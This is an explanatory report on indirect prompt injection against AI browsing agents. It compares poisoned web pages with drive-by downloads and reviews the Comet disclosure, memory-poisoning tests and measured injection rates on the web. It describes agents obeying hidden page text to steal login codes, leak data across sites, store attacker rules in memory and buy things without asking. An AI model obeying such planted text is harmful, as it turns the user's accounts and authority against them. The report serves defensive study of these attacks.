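# Poisoned Web Pages and Browsing Agents: What Drive-By Downloads and Web Defenses Teach

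## How a browsing agent reads a page, and what passive exposure means

A browsing agent is an AI model that opens web pages and acts on them for a user, for example by clicking, typing or buying. Some agents are part of a browser, such as Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity. Others, such as the open-source framework Browser Use, control an ordinary browser from outside. Each is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply.

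Strangers write the pages such an agent reads, and they can write for the model as easily as for the person using it. Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for text in outside content meant to make a model follow the writer's instructions instead of the user's. A web page containing such text is a poisoned page, whoever put the text there. An agent can come across one during a routine task such as comparing prices. People who browse for themselves have long faced a similar hazard, the drive-by download, in which a page uses a flaw in the browser or a plug-in to install malware on a visitor's computer without consent. Browser makers spent years building defences against these downloads. Whether the same defences would protect an agent depends first on what the agent takes in when it opens a page.

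### From the request to the click

Suppose a user asks for a flight to London next Friday, an example from Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*, a 2025 post from the browser maker Brave. The model cannot open a web page by itself, so it depends on a harness, the ordinary program code around the model. The harness fetches pages, passes them to the model in a readable form and carries out the model's choices. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent observes the current state, reasons about the next step, picks an action, executes it and uses the outcome in the next round.

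The harness starts by fetching a page, such as a list of fares. The page usually mixes first-party content, which comes from the site's operator, with third-party content, which comes from users, advertisers and other outsiders. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements in which third parties appeared on 92 percent of pages and the median site among the top thousand included 66 of them. A browser separates content by origin, the combination of protocol, host name and port, so that code from one origin cannot read or act on another's content.

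Next the harness converts the page into a format that depends on the harness's design. The crudest is plain text, which keeps the words and drops the markup. HTML, the page's source code, keeps the markup, along with comments and other content that visitors don't see. The raw response also includes the technical headers that a server sends with the page. Many agents use a structured snapshot, often taken from the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. A harness can also send a screenshot. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows one wiki page in several of these forms. In HTML, the link to the home page is a tag with an address and several attributes. In the accessibility tree, it is a number, the word "link" and the label "Home", and in the screenshot it is a word on the screen.

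Each way of reading a page has drawbacks. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), full page source quickly becomes impractical on realistic sites, and the accessibility tree has gaps where developers skipped the extra work of making a site accessible, so some designs combine the tree with screenshots. In the tests in *Read More, Think More* (2026), stronger commercial models did better with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker open models often did worse with HTML. Among existing products, Kang and colleagues list OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents of Anthropic and Google as working from screenshots, Browser Use from page structure, and AutoGen's WebSurfer from the accessibility tree.

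The form in which an agent receives a page matters for security because it affects which text the agent reads. An agent that works from page structure may take in text that is off-screen or invisible to a human visitor. Screenshots exclude some of this text, but attackers can still hide text in them. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that Comet picked up instructions from text almost too faint for a person to see.

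The harness then combines the page with the user's request. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) lists what one text-based agent receives at every step: the user's instruction, the last action with any error message, the address of the current page and a flattened accessibility tree. The prompt in *BrowserAgent* (2025) is similar, with the user's objective and the page's tree together in one input. The model replies with an action, usually identifying an element by its number, or by its coordinates if it works from a screenshot. The harness performs the action, often in a browser where the user is already logged in to several sites, and the cycle repeats.

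### No firm line between instructions and data

Older software can separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who publishes without a surname) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for ordinary data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the contents of the field as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it takes its whole input as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. David C therefore thinks it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely.

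Developers label some parts of the input as coming from the user and others, including web pages, as coming from a tool. They intend the model to obey the first and use the second only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels register in the model's internal activity. They placed identical passages of web text under different labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from that activity. Because the text was the same, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening, where its scores depended almost entirely on writing style rather than on the labels. Passages written in the style of one role scored 85 percent for that role under the correct labels, 83 percent with the labels removed, and 85 percent when the whole conversation carried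 a different role's label.

The gardening test used one small open model, though Ye and colleagues found similar results in others. The measured confusion also predicted whether attempts to make an agent leak data would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2 percent where measured confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

Labels still help somewhat. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering, but not as a hard security boundary. Consistent with this, the models tested in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) followed injected text less often when they received the page as a structured snapshot than when they received it as plain text. Such cues only make a model less likely to follow injected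 text, whereas the browser's rule about origins forbids the access outright, whatever the page says.

The phrase "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the suspected attacker was usually the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection. They argued that once an application fetches outside text for a model, anyone who can write that text can reach the model without access to the application, and processing the text resembles running a stranger's program. One of their demonstrations used Bing Chat, whose sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the page the user had open. Text on the page affected the model even when the user could not see it. Security engineers have an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

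### The Comet disclosure

Chaikin and Sahib published the best-known case on 20 August 2025. They found that when a user asked Comet to summarize a page, the browser sent part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. They demonstrated the risk with a Reddit comment that hid instructions behind a spoiler tag.

A user opened the post in Comet and clicked the button to summarize it. The assistant read the comment along with the rest of the page and followed its instructions, with no further action from the user. It looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and started a login that made Perplexity send a one-time code. It then opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, read the code, and posted both the address and the code as a reply on Reddit. An attacker could collect them there and take over the Perplexity account.

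The browser's usual protections did not prevent this. Rules about origins stop Reddit's code from reading Gmail, but they do not stop a user from opening Gmail and copying something out. The assistant could do the same because it had the user's privileges. Chaikin and Sahib call the rules "effectively useless" in this situation. Sites also sanitize comments to remove executable code, but as Iqbal points out, an injection in plain words contains none.

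Brave was building a rival assistant, and this was a staged demonstration with no real victim. But an audit that Perplexity itself commissioned before Comet's launch also supports the finding. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that in April 2025 the auditors extracted a user's email from Gmail after the user asked for a summary of a page the auditors controlled.

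Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity made a first fix by 27 July, but a retest the next day showed that it was incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. After publication, Brave added that Perplexity had still not fully dealt with this kind of attack, but Perplexity's head of communications said it was fixed, in a statement carried by PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*.

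### What counts as passive exposure

Passive exposure means encountering a poisoned page during ordinary browsing, without the attacker contacting the user or the agent, as happened to the Reddit user. Exposure is still passive if the attacker pushes the page up the search results, since that addresses no one in particular, and Greshake and colleagues list it among their passive methods. The user doesn't even have to ask for the page to be read. Chaikin and Sahib found that in the Fellou browser, asking the assistant to go to a site was enough to send the site's text to the model. How often a model follows the injected instruction after exposure is a separate quantity, called its compliance rate.

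The definition excludes a prompt that an attacker types directly into a model, because no web page is involved. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this direct prompt injection.

Malicious messages come closer to passive exposure. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers had aimed at ChatGPT, disguised as a follow-up on a company restructuring. In testing, it worked half the time when the user asked for research on the day's mail. The email carried an indirect prompt injection, since the text sat in outside content, but the exposure was not passive because the attacker chose a recipient and delivered the text to an inbox. Exposure is also not passive with the crafted link that Schneier describes in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*. The link's address contained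 hidden instructions for Comet, and an attacker would put it in front of targeted users.

An attacker poisons training data by planting material that developers later use to train a model, so the damage is built into the model for everyone who uses it. An injection instead acts when a model reads it, and it leaves the model unchanged. Its influence normally ends with the session, unless the agent has saved the text to a lasting memory, a possibility that Greshake and colleagues raise. One page could in principle harm both an agent that reads it and a model later trained on it.

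### Three hard cases

Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue* describes a test in which the security firm Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Iqbal notes, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. The shop was a fraud rather than a poisoned page, because Comet was following the user's instruction and nothing in the shop was meant to replace it. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) treats false content as an attack on an agent's judgment. Its experiments place one, three or five malicious passages among ten that the agent retrieves, and measure how often the agent reaches a wrong verdict, excluding cases where it abstains.

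The line between an injection and an ordinary falsehood can blur. OpenAI argues that spotting a well-developed injection has become the same problem as spotting a lie. A lie can have the same effect as an instruction, as when a page claims that the user has already approved a payment. The best test is probably whether the falsehood serves to make the agent do something the user never asked for. If it only corrupts the facts the agent uses to carry out the user's own request, it is not an injection.

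Unit 42 put a notice to AI readers at the top of its own article, asking agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it discusses. The notice is not an injection, because it doesn't interfere with a user's request for a summary. If a site owner instead orders any AI system to abandon its task or return gibberish, the owner's wish displaces the user's, and the text meets the definition of an injection even if the owner has every right to keep machines out. Khodayari and colleagues count such protective texts as injections, and found that site operators had placed most of the injections they confirmed. An agent that encounters a protective text has undergone passive exposure, though probably a harmless kind.

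A robots.txt file, which lists the pages a site's owner wants crawlers to leave alone, does not count as passive exposure if it only states access rules. Quoted injections do not count either. Google found that many apparent injections on the web are in research papers and security articles, where they are not meant as instructions, though a model might mistakenly follow them.

A comment planted on a respectable site poisons the page even though the site's operator wrote none of the malicious text. OpenAI says early injections could be as simple as an edit to a Wikipedia article. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tests agents on copies of Amazon, LinkedIn and four other services because their reviews, comments, posts and profiles give outsiders so much room to write.

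An agent has little evidence for telling such a comment from the article above it, because flattening the page discards most of the signs of who wrote what. Browsers also keep an incomplete record of where content came from. Iqbal found that on 1,270 real pages, the standard attribution method credited the site with 58.7 percent of the elements that third parties had created or modified. His finer-grained method trusts whatever the site's server and scripts deliver, so it would still attribute an ordinary user comment served by the site to the site itself.

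Whether exposure is passive depends on how the user reached the page. Someone who scrolls through a thread and asks the agent to summarize it is passively exposed to a poisoned comment there. If the attacker emails a link to that thread to a chosen person, the same comment becomes part of a targeted message.

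## Drive-by downloads and how far the comparison holds

MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems already groups poisoned pages with drive-by downloads. Its entry *Drive-by Compromise* covers both a person who visits a harmful website during normal browsing and an AI agent that retrieves information from the web for a user. How well the label fits both cases depends on which parts of a drive-by download have a counterpart in an agent.

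### From landing page to installed malware

Attackers used to connect to a victim's computer from outside and exploit programs that accepted network connections. Drive-by downloads became popular because firewalls and home routers increasingly blocked those connections but still let the victim's browser fetch pages. In *All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us*, Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues (2008) call the new approach pull-based because the victim's browser fetches the attack.

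A drive-by download starts when a browser opens a landing page, often an ordinary page on a legitimate site. An attacker has added a short piece of HTML to the page, typically an iframe, which loads a second page inside the first. Attackers often shrink the iframe to zero pixels, so the visitor sees nothing unusual, but the browser still loads its contents. The iframe's address may lead to the attacker's server directly or through several redirects.

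The browser eventually receives an exploit, a script usually written in JavaScript that targets a flaw in the browser or in a plug-in such as a document reader. Normally a browser stops a page's scripts from saving and starting programs on the computer. The exploit uses the flaw to get around this restriction and make the browser download malware from another server, the distribution site. The malware then installs itself and runs.

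One of the two most common exploits in Google's early data used a flaw in Microsoft Data Access Components, a part of Windows. *The Ghost In The Browser* (Provos, McNamee and colleagues, 2007) describes how a script of about twenty lines could fetch a program, save it to disk and launch it. Other scripts first listed the visitor's software and then requested exploits that matched it, as exploit kits also do.

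### How malware reached legitimate sites

The 2007 paper identifies four routes by which attackers got their code onto other people's sites: hacked servers, user contributions, advertising and third-party widgets.

Attackers most often broke into servers through flaws in applications such as forum software. On one forum, someone had put two iframes into the copyright notice at the foot of every page, so opening any page exposed the visitor to infection. After a visit, the researchers' test computer was running more than 50 malware programs.

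Attackers could plant malicious code on some sites without breaking in, by posting it as user content. Many sites accepted comments, profiles or reviews containing a limited set of HTML tags, and some filtered them so poorly that a visitor could post an iframe or a script. Attackers used automated tools to add thousands of such posts to bulletin boards.

Advertising spread control of a page among companies that its owner had never dealt with. In December 2006, a video-sharing site showed a banner from a large American advertising company. The banner's code fetched code from a second large company, which led to a smaller company and then to a Russian one. The Russian company's iframe redirected the browser to a server that tried several exploits. The companies at the start of the chain very likely knew nothing about the attack.

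Widgets are small pieces of outside code that add a feature to a page, such as a visitor counter. One site had used a free counter since June 2002 without trouble. In 2006 the counter's code changed and began attacking everyone who opened a page that used it.

### What Google measured

For the 2007 paper, the researchers examined about 4.5 million URLs in depth and found 450,000 that launched drive-by downloads. A filter had already picked out these pages because they looked suspicious, so the 10 percent rate is not an estimate for the web as a whole.

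The 2008 study used a larger version of the same design and covered January to October 2007. Its first stage processed roughly a billion pages a day from Google's copy of the web. A machine-learning system scored each page for signs such as out-of-place iframes and deliberately obscured JavaScript, and passed about a million URLs a day to the second stage. The researchers added random samples and user-reported URLs.

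In the second stage, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) opened each URL in an unpatched version of Internet Explorer. For about two minutes, the system watched for new processes and for changes to files and the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. It classified a URL as malicious only if the changes passed a threshold and at least one antivirus program flagged something the browser had received.

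Provos and colleagues checked 66,534,330 URLs and classified 3,417,590 as malicious by these criteria. These belonged to 181,699 landing sites, and the malware came from 9,340 distribution sites. Another 3,385,889 URLs caused enough changes to look suspicious, but no antivirus program recognised what they delivered. The totals are probably too low, because the first stage caught only about 60 percent of malicious pages at the setting the researchers chose.

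They also found that, on average, about 1.3 percent of Google queries returned at least one malicious URL. Among the million URLs that appeared most often in search results, about 6,000 belonged to sites that had been malicious at some point during the study, and the most popular landing page ranked 1,588th.

Neither figure measures how many people's computers were infected. Provos and his co-authors cautioned that their test machines were deliberately vulnerable, and that visitors who kept their software up to date would be far safer.

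### Six premises

The analogy rests on six premises about drive-by downloads that might also be true of poisoned pages.

| Premise | Does it hold for browsing agents? |
|---|---|
| Visiting is enough | Yes, though models often ignore the injected text |
| Reputable sites carry the attack | In part: the routes are open, but most known injections come from site operators |
| The page gets the visitor's machine to do its bidding | In part: the effect is similar, but the method is closer to deception |
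| The harm uses the visitor's own authority | Yes, and more directly than with malware |
| The compromise outlasts the visit | In part: only if the agent has a lasting memory |
| There is a definite flaw to repair | No |

### Visiting is enough

The 2008 study counted only attacks that needed no further action from the user once the page had opened. Attacks through poisoned pages meet the same condition, as the Comet and Fellou cases show.

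Exposure does not always lead to harm in either case. In *Peering Through the iFrame*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues measured how often visits led to infection in a campaign that spread the Mebroot malware. Code on the hacked sites used the date to calculate new addresses for the attackers' server. The researchers worked out the formula and registered 22 of the addresses before the criminals did, so victims' browsers connected to the researchers' servers instead. Over four months in 2009, between 25 and 42 percent of visitors at any given time had computers with at least one flaw that the campaign could exploit.

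In April 2010, researchers watched the traffic of a real Mebroot server for a week. Browsers at 202,879 internet addresses contacted it, and 45,816 of them, or 22.6 percent, downloaded the malware. Some antivirus programs may still have stopped it from running.

Compliance rates for injections found on real pages are lower, at most 8 percent in the tests by Khodayari and colleagues, for smaller models reading plain text. But the two percentages describe different kinds of risk. A computer without any of the flaws that Mebroot used was safe from its exploits on every visit, whereas an agent that ignores an injection once may follow it the next time. The malicious email that OpenAI reproduced succeeded half the time with the same request from the user.

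### Reputable sites carry the attack

Avoiding disreputable sites gave people little protection from drive-by downloads. The 2008 study found that, in a random sample of URLs, adult pages were the most likely to be malicious, but most of the malicious pages were in other categories. Advertising made the problem worse on popular sites. Only 2 percent of landing sites delivered malware through ads, but those sites accounted for 12 percent of all landing-site appearances in search results.

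An attacker can use all four routes to reach an agent. *Mind the Web* (2025) notes that agents process everything on a page as input to the model, including user comments, forum posts and ads, so an attacker doesn't need to inject code. This makes user contributions a much easier route than they were for malware. Spreading a drive-by download through a comment required a site that failed to filter out iframes and scripts, but an injection written in plain words gets through even if that filter works perfectly.

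There is less evidence that attackers use these routes against agents. Site operators themselves placed most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. Some site owners willingly took part in drive-by downloads too, and one organisation in the 2007 study offered webmasters $7 for every 10,000 unique views of its malicious iframe. But the other routes feature far more in Google's studies. Hacked servers, careless filtering and resold advertising space all exposed people to malware on ordinary sites. For agents, the premise so far is a better description of where an attack could appear than of where injections usually do.

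### The page gets the visitor's machine to do its bidding

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, argue that injected text can act as a kind of script for an agent. In their test, a user has the agent handle private information, such as payment details, on one site, then gives it a harmless task on a second site. An attacker has planted instructions on the second site to copy the private information onto the page. The same-origin policy would stop a real script on that page from reading the information, but the agent still has it in its history and can type it in.

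Wang and colleagues ran the test on five agentic browsers and six underlying models, with ten kinds of site holding the information and five kinds receiving it. They considered attackers who owned the receiving site and attackers who could only post on it. Data crossed between origins so often that they concluded the browser's own rule was no longer enough.

A prompt injection resembles an exploit in its outcome, since both use an attacker's text to make the visitor's software act for the attacker. An exploit does this through a programming error, and once it works the attacker can run any program. An injection works only if the model treats the text as something it should act on, and the model can take only the actions its harness offers. OpenAI reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people.

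Google's researchers had already found this kind of manipulation alongside drive-by downloads. When a visitor's computer had no flaw to exploit, some attackers showed a page that looked like a video player and asked the visitor to install malware presented as a missing "codec", a component for playing video. The 2008 study excluded such tricks because the visitor takes part in the installation. A poisoned page resembles both methods. The attacker still relies on deception, but the target is the model, and the user may never see the message.

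### The harm uses the visitor's own authority

Criminals who infect a computer through a drive-by download profit from the data on it. Polychronakis, Mavrommatis and Provos found in *Ghost turns Zombie* that infected machines sent their owners' address books to criminals, who built large databases of email addresses from them. The Mebroot malware could install an add-on called Torpig, which collected card numbers and banking details. Criminals who steal a password this way still have to log in with it. An attacker who controls an agent can skip that step because, as *SPIDES* (2026) points out, an injection can make the agent act in accounts where the user is already logged in.

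An agent that obeys a malicious comment also has wider authority than an injected script would. In cross-site scripting, the classic attack through badly filtered comments, the attacker's code runs with the authority of the page that contains it, while the agent acts with the user's authority on every site where the user is logged in. Iqbal adds that several browser protections depend on a person being present. A browser opens some pop-ups only after a real click, asks before letting a site use the camera, and shows the site's address so that the user can check it. These protections are much less useful when the agent does the clicking and the user is looking elsewhere.

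An agent can misuse this authority even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues describe a page that displays a second site's content in an iframe, where the page's own scripts can't read it. If the user asks the agent to write a summary of the page in one of the page's text boxes, the agent may include the second site's content and so reveal it to the first site.

Agents are also exposed to actual drive-by downloads, because they open pages in a real browser. *SPIDES* notes that traditional exploits can still target that browser directly.

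### The compromise outlasts the visit

Drive-by downloads were worthwhile for attackers because the malware stayed on the victim's computer. In the 2008 study, one visit to a malicious URL led to eight downloaded programs on average and 60 at most. The researchers detected registry changes after visits to 57.5 percent of landing pages, and the most common kind let the malware restart after a reboot. Mebroot wrote itself into the master boot record, the part of the disk that a computer reads first when it starts.

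An injection can match this only when the agent has a memory that stores preferences and facts and brings them into later conversations. An attacker who gets an instruction into that memory can influence tasks unrelated to the original page.

Companies are already trying to do this. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the user's AI assistant with a request already filled in. It was a request to write a summary, but also to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. In 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses seeking promotion. Some website owners could add the buttons with a free tool.

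These cases show that people want lasting influence over assistants, but they are weak evidence about passive exposure. The user had to click a button, and the prompt reached the assistant as if the user had typed it. Microsoft lists hidden text in web pages as another way to plant a memory, but it did not observe that method. It also counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. How well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its Copilot assistant.

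Laboratory tests come closer to an attack through a poisoned page. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task involving outside content that contained an unauthorised rule. In one example, an imported note contained an instruction to name Harbor Clearing as the recipient in future expense summaries. If the agent stored the rule, the researchers removed the note, started a new session and asked for an ordinary summary, for which the correct recipient was Northstar Travel.

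Across four combinations of agent and model, agents that had stored a rule from outside content followed it in 59.38 to 76.39 percent of later sessions. In more than half of all eligible cases, the agent used the attacker's choice and still completed the user's task with no visible sign of trouble.

These percentages count only the cases in which the agent stored the rule, so they don't measure the odds that a poisoned page will take over an agent's memory. The first task also asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which made storage more likely than it would be if the agent were comparing prices. The researchers also allowed one follow-up if the first attempt failed.

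An agent's vulnerability to planted instructions depends heavily on how it manages its memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and finds that planted instructions affected later sessions in both. Hermes, which stores information more freely and automatically loads its saved memory at the start of every session, was considerably more vulnerable. These behaviors also make an agent more useful on long projects, so developers can't remove the risk without giving up some of the benefit.

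A planted memory is also easier to remove than Mebroot was. It is text, and most assistants have a settings page where users can read and delete stored memories, though they have to think to look there.

### There is a definite flaw to repair

Each drive-by download depended on a specific bug in a specific program. Once the program's maker knew about the bug, it could release a corrected version, and the exploit would fail on every computer that installed it. Stone-Gross and colleagues observed that when Adobe released a new version of its Flash plug-in at the end of July 2009, the number of visitors with a vulnerable plug-in fell almost immediately by about 10 percent.

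Fixes protected only the users who received them. In the same data, more than 92 percent of Chrome users had the latest version at any given time, because Chrome updated itself silently. The figure was about 44 percent for Opera, which users had to update by hand. Even so, browser makers could write a fix for every flaw and then try to deliver it.

A poisoned page needs no mistake of this kind, because it relies on the model's ability to understand instructions in ordinary language, which is also what makes the agent useful. Developers can correct errors in the surrounding software, as Perplexity did after Brave's report, and they can train models to resist malicious instructions. Iqbal's view is that such training makes the attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't make models reliable. OpenAI, which sells a browser with an agent in it, has said that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to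 be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025) and has compared it to scams and social engineering. The fake codec couldn't be patched either, because it depended on the visitor agreeing to install a program and not on an error in the browser.

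## How much poisoned content is on the web, and how often models obey it

The risk from passive exposure depends on how often agents open poisoned pages, how often models obey the injected instructions, and what those instructions are. Khodayari and colleagues published measurements of all three in April 2026. Google and several security companies also looked for injections on live sites but reported fewer numbers.

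### The largest count

Common Crawl is a large public archive of web pages. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of its October 2025 edition, which came to 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts. (A host is the server name in an address, such as en.wikipedia.org.)

The team searched for 3,963 phrases because running a machine-learning detector over that many pages would have cost too much. They collected typical wordings from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then produced more by swapping in common alternatives. The search matched 27,860 passages, many of them harmless, such as injections quoted in tutorials and news articles. Two reviewers sorted the matches, judging similar ones as a group, and kept a passage only if it worked as an instruction to a machine and was not just a quotation or an example. The team accepted every match in HTTP headers without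 review because they considered such phrases very unlikely to have an ordinary use there.

This left 12,075 injections, fewer than half of the matches, on 9,676 pages. The pages were on 285 hosts, about one host in 87,000, with an average of 34 poisoned pages each. An operator can add the same text to every page of a site by changing one template or server setting, so the number of pages is a poor measure of how many operators were doing this.

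Site operators were responsible for 80.6 percent of the injections. Another 17.6 percent were in material that outsiders publish through a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. These 2,058 pages belong to only 25 hosts but may have many authors. Comments and similar user posts accounted for 1.8 percent, on 127 pages. This was the rarest form of the attack in this count, though it is the best known and the one Brave used in its Comet demonstration. However, Common Crawl probably misses a lot of social media, where comments are most plentiful.

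The researchers also collected examples through Censys and Shodan, services that find servers by scanning internet addresses. This brought the collection to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The extra examples help show what people write but not how common injections are, because the team retrieved only pages that already matched a phrase.

### What the injections ask for

The researchers grouped the injections by meaning and labelled each group by hand. An injection could have more than one aim, so the figures in the table add up to more than the total.

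| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's work | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not reuse this page or train a model on it |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a particular word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
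| Promote something | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product or treat this page as the best source |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal secret keys or the developer's instructions |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as hostile, and protection and identification as defensive, but in practice hostile and defensive uses overlap. The most common wording in the collection is a request for random numbers, and one version also includes conditions for anyone who trains a model on the site. Its writer seems to have been spoiling a scraper's data to protect the site. Across the collection, the main targets were crawlers and scrapers, which gather pages in bulk, rather than agents working for a particular person.

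Some of the defensive texts could still cause trouble for a user. Sites try to catch automated visitors by asking them to identify themselves in job application forms, account sign-ups and support chats. An agent that obeys such a request in a job application tells the employer that a machine wrote it. The applicant may consider this a harm even though the employer wants to know.

Requests that could do serious damage were rare. Commands that delete files or database tables appeared in 157 injections, about 1 percent of the collection, and 13 injections were meant to steal data. Job candidates, or people acting for them, had planted 48 texts to get screening software to rate a candidate highly.

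### Hidden from people, but not always visible to agents

About 87 percent of the injections would have been invisible to a human visitor. Most of these were in parts of a page that a browser never displays, such as headers, comments in the source code and structured data for search engines. For the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements, the researchers opened the live pages in January 2026 and checked whether the text was too small or faint to see, covered up or off the screen. They found that 2,703 were hidden, 236 were visible, 1,583 were gone, and the rest were on pages that would not load.

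An agent may not receive the hidden text either. About half of the collection was in HTTP headers, which a screenshot or an accessibility tree does not include. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test of another format, extracted text. Saxton published an imitation council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, five of them hidden, and ran it through a text extractor. The extractor dropped an instruction in a source-code comment and one in an image description. The other four reached the model as ordinary text, including white text on a white background. The test covered only one page and one person's system, but it shows why a count of injections on the web overstates how many a given agent will read.

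The injections were often old. The researchers looked up earlier copies of the poisoned Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the 8,620 pages with a copy from a year before, 65.8 percent already contained an injection. The share was 77.3 percent six months before and 93.1 percent three months before.

A single crawl is more likely to catch an injection that stays up for years than one that appears for a week, so these figures overrepresent long-lived injections and do not show that an injection usually lasts a year. Following injections forward in time gives a different impression, since about a third of those in ordinary page elements were gone by January. Some had been in job listings that expired or forms that changed, and in other cases the site may have shown automated browsers a different page.

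### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues removed duplicate injections, drew 100 of the rest at random, and took one page containing each. They gave every page to 13 models in four formats: plain text, HTML, the raw server response including headers, and a structured snapshot. They always asked for a summary, and they read all 5,200 answers to see whether the model had followed the injection instead.

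| Models | Runs | Obeyed | Compliance rate | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 1,200 | 50 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium open models | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large open models | 1,200 | 14 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed models | 800 | 5 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

The models obeyed in 81 runs, or 1.6 percent. The rate varied widely with the format of the page, from 3.9 percent for plain text to 1.1 percent for both HTML and snapshots and 0.2 percent for raw responses. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, 8 percent. The other groups ranged from 2.4 to 3.4 percent on plain text, so the 0.6 percent for closed models is a poor guide to an agent that reduces pages to plain text.

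The researchers' explanation is that HTML and snapshots preserve signs that a passage is hidden or out of place, while plain text makes it look like part of the article. This fits the snapshot results well but is less convincing for HTML and raw responses. About a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw runs produced no usable answer, mostly because the page was too long for the model, and these runs don't show that the model resisted the poisoned content.

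In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it, in one case by switching to German.

The test is a limited guide to browsing agents because none of the models could click, buy or send anything, so it measured changes to a summary rather than actions in a browser. A real agent's harness might protect it better, or a long task with many pages might make it more vulnerable. The closed group contained only two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, and its rate is based on five runs. The results may also understate how persuasive the texts are, because three of the four formats would have left out any of the 100 that came from headers, and the model would not have seen them.

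### Google's repeated scan

Google also searched Common Crawl and published its findings on 23 April 2026. It first searched for common phrases to pick out candidate pages. Its Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it belonged to the surrounding text, and people reviewed the results.

Most of the injections were pranks, advice to AI summarizers, promotion for a business or attempts to keep AI agents away. One prank asked assistants to change their tone. Another injection sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading, presumably to waste their resources. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several injections meant to delete files on a user's machine. Google thought the deletion example it published was unlikely to work, and its data-theft example came from a site author running an experiment. It found no significant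 use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

Google's findings are similar to those of the larger count. The agreement lends both some support because Google sorted its candidates differently, but the two are not fully independent, since both teams used the same archive and began with a list of known phrases.

Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found 32 percent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. This is useful evidence of a trend, but Google did not say how many cases there were, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also did not say how many sites were involved, and a single operator can add hundreds of pages at once by changing a template. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

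### What security companies found

On 3 March 2026, Unit 42 reported on injections found in the data its own systems collect. The most common aim was irrelevant output, at 28.6 percent, followed by data destruction at 14.2 percent and getting past AI content moderation at 9.5 percent. The report also described a scam page designed to get approval from an AI advertising reviewer, and twelve other cases. Some of these cases were pages that contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, buy running shoes, make a donation or sign up for a paid plan.

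These proportions differ sharply from those in the academic study. Destructive commands made up 14.2 percent of Unit 42's cases but about 1 percent of the academic collection. Visible text was the most common way to present an injection in Unit 42's data, at 37.8 percent, while the academic study found very few visible injections. Unit 42 may see a more dangerous part of the web because its job is to find malicious sites. It gave percentages without a total, so readers can't tell whether 14.2 percent means a handful of pages or thousands.

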